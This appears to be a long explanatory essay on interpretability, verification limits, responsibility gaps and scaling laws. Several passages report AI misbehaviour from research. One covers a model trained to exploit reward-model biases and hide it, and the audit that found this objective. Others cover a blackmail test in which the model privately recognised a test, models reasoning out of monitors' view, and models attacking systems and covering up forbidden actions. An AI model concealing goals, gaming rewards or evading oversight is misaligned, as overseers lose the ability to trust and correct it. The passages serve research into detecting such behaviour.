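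Methods that check many inputs at once also have a limit. Many networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which are neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. A safety engineer might want to know whether any input in a certain range leads to an output in a forbidden range. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. The engineer can quickly check a proposed input by running the network on it. But a method that always found such an input quickly, whenever one exists, would also quickly solve a large class of other problems, including many scheduling problems, and most computer scientists believe there is no such method.

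The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a host must invite Ann, Bob or Carla, and writes 1 for each person invited and 0 for each person left out. The formula

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 0 if all three stay at home and 1 otherwise. A network can contain hundreds of such formulas, one for each of the host's conditions, and add up the results. (To express "not Ann", it uses 1 − a in place of a.) Asking whether any input brings the total to its maximum is then the same as asking whether any guest list meets every condition, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

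Like Turing's and Rice's theorems, this result is about a method that must handle every case. Katz and colleagues also built a tool, Reluplex, and used it to verify properties of networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, each of which can be on or off. That gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, but the tool could rule out most of them without trying them individually. Language models are much larger, and the properties people care about are harder to express as ranges of numbers.

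### Shorter proofs from knowledge of mechanism

Knowing how a program works can make it much easier to check. After three steps of training, the converter's weight was 2.984 instead of 3. To prove that its answer is within 1% for every whole number of yards up to a million, a person could run it a million times. But if they know that it only multiplies the number of yards by its weight, they can calculate that the error is always 0.016/3, or about 0.5%.

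In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. The researchers also examined the weights and worked out the mechanism. The network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much as 40. It then copies the number with the most attention.

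They used this knowledge to write shorter proofs that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. One strategy uses a theorem that if the network handles certain lists with at most three different numbers correctly, it must also handle the related mixed lists correctly. An even shorter proof groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
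|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Try only the simple lists | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also lump small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks' actual accuracy is about 99.92%. The shorter proofs guarantee less because the mechanism they describe only approximates what the network does, and a proof has to allow for the worst effect that difference could have. Gross and colleagues also estimated how many numbers each proof leaves for someone to fill in by observation. The estimate falls from about a billion for trying every input to about 8,000 for the shortest proof in the table. This gives a way to measure understanding, since a better explanation makes the proof shorter for the same guarantee or the guarantee stronger for the same length.

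The method has exposed gaps in explanations that had looked sound. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 small networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given two rearrangements, a network should output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Two earlier teams had offered different explanations of how such networks do this. Wu and colleagues found a symmetry that both teams had missed, which let them check an idealised version of the network with a single run and then calculate how much the real network could differ from it. Their proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

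The proof guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. The researchers looked into these failures and found that many of the networks didn't fit their explanation. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network. Researchers had usually tested that earlier explanation by altering parts of a network and watching the effect, but this test gave similarly encouraging results even on a network where the explanation could not be true. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may have assumed larger errors than they needed to.

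These worst-case assumptions are the main obstacle to handling larger models. When several parts of a network are simplified separately, the worst case is that all the errors add up, though some will probably cancel out. Gross and colleagues found that the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about whether whole networks can be compressed would also apply to whatever a good explanation leaves out.

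Later work has extended the method to other small networks, such as the ones that do clock arithmetic in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). A person had to write each kind of proof by hand, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate one automatically. It uses a crosscoder, which describes activity across a network's layers as a mixture of simpler features. The researchers tested this on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories. They got a meaningful guarantee within individual layers but not for the whole model, and they say the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

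Compact proofs can measure how well someone understands a network's performance only on tasks where success is exactly defined, such as outputting the largest number. Nobody has a formula for "does not mislead the customer", so even a perfect version of the method could not be applied to that goal.

### Group decisions that leave nobody responsible

Philosophers and computer scientists have also used proofs to study when a group can cause an outcome for which no member is responsible. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if three conditions are met: the person can act on purpose and tell right from wrong, their action contributed to that feature, and they could have done something less likely to contribute to it.

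A void occurs when nobody is responsible for some feature of an outcome, and fragmentation occurs when different people are responsible for different features. For example, a hiring committee is split three ways between Alice and Ben, who are both theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. Ben is hired on the chair's casting vote. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not for the hiring of a man. The theorem is that any procedure that never allows voids or fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one member can force any outcome.

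Suppose each member pushes as hard as possible for a different candidate. Those whose candidates lose did all they could to prevent it, so they aren't responsible for that loss. If responsibility can't fragment, they aren't responsible for any other feature of the result either. Only the winner's backer can then be responsible for the whole result. The full proof shows that a procedure can guarantee that someone is responsible for the whole result only if one member always has the power to decide.

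The theorem assumes that everyone involved is a moral agent and knows the relevant facts about the decision. AI use often violates both assumptions, since the software is probably not a moral agent and the people may not know how it will behave. But these violations make voids more likely, so the assumptions, if anything, favor avoiding voids. The requirement that responsibility never fragment matters more, and there seems to be little reason for it. If a developer tests a diagnostic system only on adults and a hospital uses it on children, the developer may be responsible for poor documentation and the hospital for ignoring the patients' ages. Braham and van Hees themselves conclude that people should accept fragmentation to avoid voids.

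Results differ under the stricter test in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), which counts people as responsible only if they could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse clemency to an innocent prisoner, there is a responsibility gap: neither is responsible on this test, because neither could have guaranteed clemency alone. Many procedures without a dictator avoid such gaps, but determining whether a given procedure does is in general very hard computationally, probably harder than solving NP-complete problems.

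In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) suggest asking who is responsible for the responsibility gap. If nobody reviews a conference paper because the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for the fact that no one is responsible for the missing review. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a fixed number of parties each act once, in turn, and know what the earlier ones did, repeating this question always eventually identifies someone responsible. A hospital manager who installs a diagnostic system and puts nobody in charge of it is in much the same position as the chair.

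### The Accountability Horizon

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, published a theorem specifically about people working with AI agents, which they present as a proof of the responsibility gap that Matthias had described. It concerns loops, in which people and AI agents keep reacting to one another. They set out four axioms for assigning responsibility:

- **Attributability:** nobody bears responsibility for an outcome that their action did not affect.
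- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share of responsibility is larger than the probability of the outcome, given their action and what they knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

Each AI agent gets an autonomy score, which is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that there are outcomes nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has n members, their shares of responsibility can then add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Completeness fails when this total is below 1, which happens when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/n. For example, with three members and a Λ of 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is left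 over.

None of their three main examples crosses the threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, against a threshold of 0.667 for both, and a legislative system has no loop. They had to raise the trading system's autonomy to get a case above the threshold. They also simulated 3,000 groups, but they acknowledge that this tested only whether the model is consistent with itself.

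The axioms fit ordinary responsibility poorly, with or without AI. Suppose a driver alone on the road runs a red light, with a 1 in 50 chance of hitting a pedestrian, and hits one. The foreseeability bound caps the driver's responsibility at 2%, and completeness then fails because there is nobody else to take the other 98%. Most people would say the driver is fully to blame, because the risk was foreseeable even though the accident was unlikely. The law also often holds each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm, so shares need not add up to 100%.

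The limit on foresight is doubtful too, because it relies on the assumption that people who know little about what an agent is thinking must give the outcome a low probability. If a trading agent loses money on nine days out of ten, its supervisor can predict a loss tomorrow with 90% confidence without knowing why. An appendix to the paper includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the main theorem does not.

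The theorem also considers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects. In real use, the company that trained the agent and the manager who bought it usually affect what happens, and they could bear some of the responsibility that the theorem leaves over. The AI agents inside the loop also get shares. In the hospital loop, which has one doctor and two AI agents, the doctor's share can be at most 0.825. Anyone who thinks machines can't be responsible would find a gap even in this system, which Tibebu and Shemtaga place well below the horizon.

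## Experiments that look inside trained networks

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a trained network, so they don't lack data for explaining how it works. But it is hard to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds right. It helps them to try their methods first on a system that someone already understands.

### A microprocessor as a practice brain

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a computer chip the way neuroscientists study a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and several other early home computers. Engineers had designed every part of it for a purpose, and enthusiasts had since photographed it and written a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Jonas and Kording studied the simulated chip as it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

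"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed each transistor in a simulated chip in turn to see which of three video games would still start. For about 45% of the transistors, the removal made no difference, and for roughly another 45%, it stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. Each of these does a small general job, such as helping to add two binary digits, which happened to matter in that game and not in the others. A neuroscientist who found a brain region necessary for only one behaviour might well call it the centre for that behaviour, but the same reasoning would wrongly identify some transistors as specific to Donkey Kong.

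Other standard methods had similar trouble. The activity of a few transistors varied with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn, although they had no direct role in brightness. A statistical search for patterns across the whole chip picked out its clock signal, among other things, but Jonas and Kording could recognise it only because they already knew the design. None of the methods recovered the textbook explanation that transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and small memories, and these carry out a program's instructions.

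A researcher can collect true facts about which parts of a system matter and still not know how it works. The experiment was a little unfair to neuroscience, though, because a video game is already complicated. A researcher who could write tiny programs for the chip, such as one that only adds 1 and 1, would probably have found the adder.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on a similarly simple task, adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112. Sums start again from 0 at 113, as a clock starts again at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network saw the answers to 30% of them in training. It memorised these early on and did badly on the rest. Thousands of training rounds later, it began to get the other pairs right too, so it must have found a method for working them out.

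Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. The network places each number on a circle, combines the two positions, and then scores every candidate answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is a whole number that sets how many times the circle winds round. A cosine is a wave that equals 1 after every full turn and less in between. If c is right, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, which makes the angle a whole number of turns, and the score is 1 whatever k is. With a = 100, b = 50 and c = 37, for instance, a + b − c is exactly 113.

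A single wave can't reliably separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five values of k and added up the scores, and no wrong answer scores high on all five. The table shows the scores for 100 + 50, with every wave weighted equally for simplicity.

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
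|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The training code contains no reference to trigonometry. The people who ran the training knew exactly how the network was constructed, but they still had to discover that it used trigonometry.

Good evidence supports their explanation. A formula made of the five waves accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed those waves from the network's activity, it could no longer add. When they removed the other waves instead, it did no worse and sometimes slightly better. Jonas and Kording had also removed parts, but they had no explanation they could use to predict what each removal would do. The wave method was also building up in the weights well before the network's answers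 to new pairs improved, so anyone watching only its test results would have thought nothing was happening.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or random starting weights could lead it to learn a different algorithm for this kind of addition from the same training data. They called the method described above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers' positions on the circle and uses its direction from the centre to work out the sum. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling 3 gives 6. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other, like 3 and 9, the midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction, so the network has to rely on circles with other values of k.

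Some networks used both methods at once. A user sees only correct sums and can't tell which method produced them. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another, even if their training differed in only one setting.

### Tracing the steps of a language model

Language models perform many tasks, most of which have no exact formula that could serve as a check, and compact proofs cannot be applied to them for the same reasons. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing the steps of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on one prompt at a time. They trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that occurs on few inputs and often has a recognisable theme, such as Texas. For any prompt, they could then draw a diagram of which features had strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer.

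When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answers Austin. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. This suggests that the model had not simply memorised the answer as a single fact. To test this explanation on the model itself, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

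The model added 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Its training text contains many such explanations, and the model apparently reproduced the usual one without access to its own steps. Asking a model how it reached an answer is therefore not a reliable way to find out, even when it has no reason to mislead anyone.

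The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were among the successes. They chose the prompts themselves, and the success rate does not measure how much of the model they understood. A person could need hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. The substitute also misses some of the model's activity and does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on.

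### A hunt for a planted motive

Explaining a model's responses to some prompts may be enough to answer one question, such as whether the model has an objective its developers would not approve of. Testing whether auditors can find such an objective requires someone to know it is there. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore planted one in a model, and in 2025 published the results of an auditing game in which other people tried to find it.

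Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a separate model that scores the chatbot's answers. Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model's training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

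Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using a mixture of conversation, searches through the data and tools that read the model's internal activity. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed.

This is weaker evidence for looking inside than it first appears, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained the incriminating documents. We can't tell from the game how much they learned from the weights and how much from searching files. Later attempts with AI agents as auditors had the same problem. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into features, only if the tool had been trained on the invented documents. An outside auditor would seldom have such data.

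### Descriptions of a network's activity in English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that worked without it. As a language model handles each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike weights, these change with every input. A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the language model. One copy, the verbalizer, translates the activations into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, because the description must then have contained real information about the activations.

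After training, the recovered numbers captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The reward did not depend on the descriptions being readable English, so the two copies of the language model could in principle have invented a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They later found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions, which is good evidence against a code.

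The descriptions have led to at least one discovery that the researchers could check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian at points before the word appeared. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English without their answers, and they found such data when they looked.

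The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's behavior. In one experiment they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its background instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activity, turned the edit back into numbers with the reconstructor, and added these to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is fairly convincing evidence because the edit did not name the kind of number they wanted.

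But the verbalizer's output also contains fabricated details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the output included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. A person can catch this kind of mistake by reading the text, but cannot check claims about the model's own processing this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes over details, especially themes that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They tested this advice only on claims about the text, and assume that it also holds for claims about the model's processing.

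Researchers can use the descriptions to look for signs that a model has recognised a safety test. One of Anthropic's tests examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and its written reasoning showed no suspicion, but the descriptions of its activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do in ordinary use, as Amodei feared.

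To measure how common this is, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions (two of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested.

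Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked their measure by changing things that should affect recognition. When they rewrote the questions to sound more natural, the measured rate of recognition fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. Pushing the model's activity towards or away from a pattern associated with testing also moved the rate in the expected direction. These results make the measure a reasonable way to compare tests. It is less reliable as evidence of suspicion, because some of what counted as awareness was quite mild. For example, a description that referred to a "GPQA-style question", after a well-known set of science questions, counted as aware, but a model could recognise the style of a test without suspecting a trick.

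Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the planted objective. Auditing agents that could use the descriptions found it without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights already carried traces of the Oxford documents. The researchers think the tool drew this knowledge out of the model. The descriptions may have come more from what the verbalizer itself had learned from the documents, and had not learned to conceal, than from the internal state of the audited model. An auditor with the weights can make such a copy of any model, so this doesn't make the tool less useful, but it makes it harder to say what the tool reads.

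### Whether single neurons are readable

Researchers turned to features and verbalizers largely because they had given up on interpreting single neurons. Too many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons wherever they do not interfere. The mix of concepts in any one neuron would then be arbitrary.

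Goodfire disputes this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay that reinterpreted the neuron for cars and cats, Cammarata calls Goodfire's view a working hypothesis. He retrained the old image-recognition model behind that example, using improvements to the layout that engineers had since adopted for other reasons. People could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer. After the retraining, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data.

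He reports something similar for language models. A neuron can output positive or negative numbers, and he calls each sign a pole. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He found much the same in models with up to trillions of weights. Many apparently unrelated jobs made sense once he traced how they had developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

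Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have changed since then, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

In the more careful companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model, which uses only some of its neurons for any given token. When they switched off the 92.2% of these active neurons that responded most weakly, the model's average error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. One of the harder tests measured how far a simulation based on the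 description could repair the damage from switching the neuron off. Where the neuron responded strongly, the simulation repaired 73% of the recoverable damage.

Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, almost any description that mentions Colorado will distinguish the right passage from random ones. A harder test would include passages about Utah. The 73% figure is better evidence, but it leaves out the weak responses, which people find hardest to interpret. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

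Goodfire also profits when people believe that networks are readable, which is a good reason to look for confirmation from outside the company. It sells tools for looking inside models and recently raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026). OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

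In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who both list Anthropic as their affiliation, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron helped produce the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are different, but the output is the same.

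*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search usually detected harmful text less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, including some with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly well beyond that task.

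Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Both commented before the companion paper came out. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) later objected, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these results hold for those companies' unpublished models, but expected at least some of the work to carry over.

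*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raised a more specific challenge. It measured how many neurons each of 23 openly available models needs per token to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, yet the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The number matters more than the share to someone trying to follow the model's work.

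Even the favourable figure leaves many neurons to interpret. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the strongest 7.8% amounts to 320 neurons in each layer for each token. If a model had 40 such layers, one token would involve 12,800 neurons, and a short answer contains hundreds of tokens. A transistor is easy to describe because it is either on or off. Jonas and Kording knew what each of the 3,510 transistors in their chip did, but their methods still did not reveal how the chip ran Donkey Kong. The label "Colorado" on a neuron is much more informative than the label "switch" on a transistor, so networks may turn out easier to follow than the chip was. But someone still has to explain how thousands of neurons work together, and *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself regards the role of combinations as an open question.

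### Narrower aims at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

While Goodfire was becoming more optimistic about reading whole networks, two of the largest groups in the field were moving away from that goal. In December 2025 Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the addition network, announced that his team at Google DeepMind would change direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. Nanda had already said in an interview, Wiblin reports, that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He thereby concedes a good deal to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who doubted that a short enough explanation exists, but he still works on interpretability and has given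 up only its most ambitious goal.

The new approach starts from a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for some safety goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing something more complex only if these fail. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where adding a pattern to the model's activity had worked better than more complex methods.

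Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey first gives reasons for urgency. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and newer models can do more without writing it out. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden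 actions, and investigators need to find out why.

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued for keeping the larger aim because it is nearly impossible to know in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could not have said what mechanics would be good for before inventing it, let alone promised results within ten years. This is true, but it doesn't help in choosing what to fund, since researchers on a programme that leads nowhere can't say in advance what it will be good for either.

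*The pragmatic interpretability trap* contains a better argument, about incentives. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, and under the new approach researchers judge both by the same scores. The methods that survive will be those that raised a score, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. The essay's example is natural language autoencoders. Nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts that an auditor wants to monitor. This is a fair criticism of these autoencoders as a way to understand a model, but it underrates them as a source of leads. Researchers who followed one lead found the faulty Russian data, and that discovery did not depend on trusting the tool.

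DeepMind also made its decision ten months before Cammarata's essay. If neurons are as readable as Goodfire reports, and AI agents can write the descriptions, full reverse-engineering could take much less work than it seemed to in 2025. Anthropic announced its own change after the essay appeared, which suggests that its team either doubts this or thinks it can't wait to find out.

### What a search can miss

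Both the narrow and the ambitious programmes can establish a mechanism for a case that researchers choose to study. When researchers replace Texas with California inside the model and it answers Sacramento, they have good evidence of how it answers that question, but they learn very little about whether it might sometimes reach an answer by another route or what it would do in cases they did not think to try.

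The audit of the planted objective shows how easily a search can miss something that is there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their successful autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, because earlier work had located a relevant feature there. When they used a layer two thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model behind them. An auditor who had tried only that later layer could have reported in good faith that there was no sign of the objective. In the blackmail test, the tool detected awareness less often than the model openly wrote about it, because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a response of several thousand.

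Looking inside a network can also reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Developers sometimes retrain a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, and then check that the model can no longer answer questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the models' answers would have missed this, though the researchers' own method might also have missed knowledge hidden in some other way.

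The five waves leave about 5% of the variation in the addition network's scores unexplained. This matters little, because a computer can try all 12,769 pairs of numbers and confirm that the unexplained part causes no wrong answers. Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, so the unexplained part of its computation might determine its response to an untested prompt.

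## Experiments on predicting behaviour from training

A developer who can't follow what happens inside a network may still hope to predict its behaviour from its training. Researchers can test whether this is possible by training a model and comparing the result with what people expected. People have forecast models' average error very well, but they have been much worse at forecasting how a model will respond to a particular kind of request.

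### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. The usual measure of its error is the loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "chocolate" gets 50%, the error is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, and if it gets 5%, the error is about 3.0. The loss is the average of these errors over all the tokens in a test text.

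In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can be certain whether a person who says "I really like" will next say "chocolate" or "cheese". The middle term is the error added by having a limited number of weights, and doubling N cuts it by about 21%. The last term is the error added by having limited text, and doubling D cuts it by about 18%. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use the formula to decide how to divide it between a bigger model and more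 text.

DeepMind already had a large model called Gopher. The analysis implied that a model a quarter of its size, trained on far more text with a similar amount of computation, would do better.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

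The researchers then trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it did beat Gopher on most tests. The formula's constants are less certain than the recommendation drawn from it. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data in 2024 and estimated a loss floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their version still gives losses close to the original figures and in the same order, at 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. The two fits differ mainly for models much larger than any Hoffmann and colleagues had trained.

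OpenAI made a bolder forecast for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, it predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, using only results from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The company reported that the forecast was highly accurate, and the final loss lies on the predicted curve in its chart, though the report gives no figure for the error. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems fairly well, but it acknowledged that some abilities were harder to predict. On one task, judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, models had been getting worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

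These are real successes, of the sort that Simon and colleagues want a theory of learning to explain. The researchers trained hundreds of smaller models, measured their performance and extended the curve. Nobody derived the 0.34 or the 0.28 from a description of the network and its training.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training as a "less interpretable process" than ordinary software engineering and proposes its loss as a measure that all developers could share. Two days later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the 13 models in the record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss on a fixed sample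 of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before that month and 17% a year after it.

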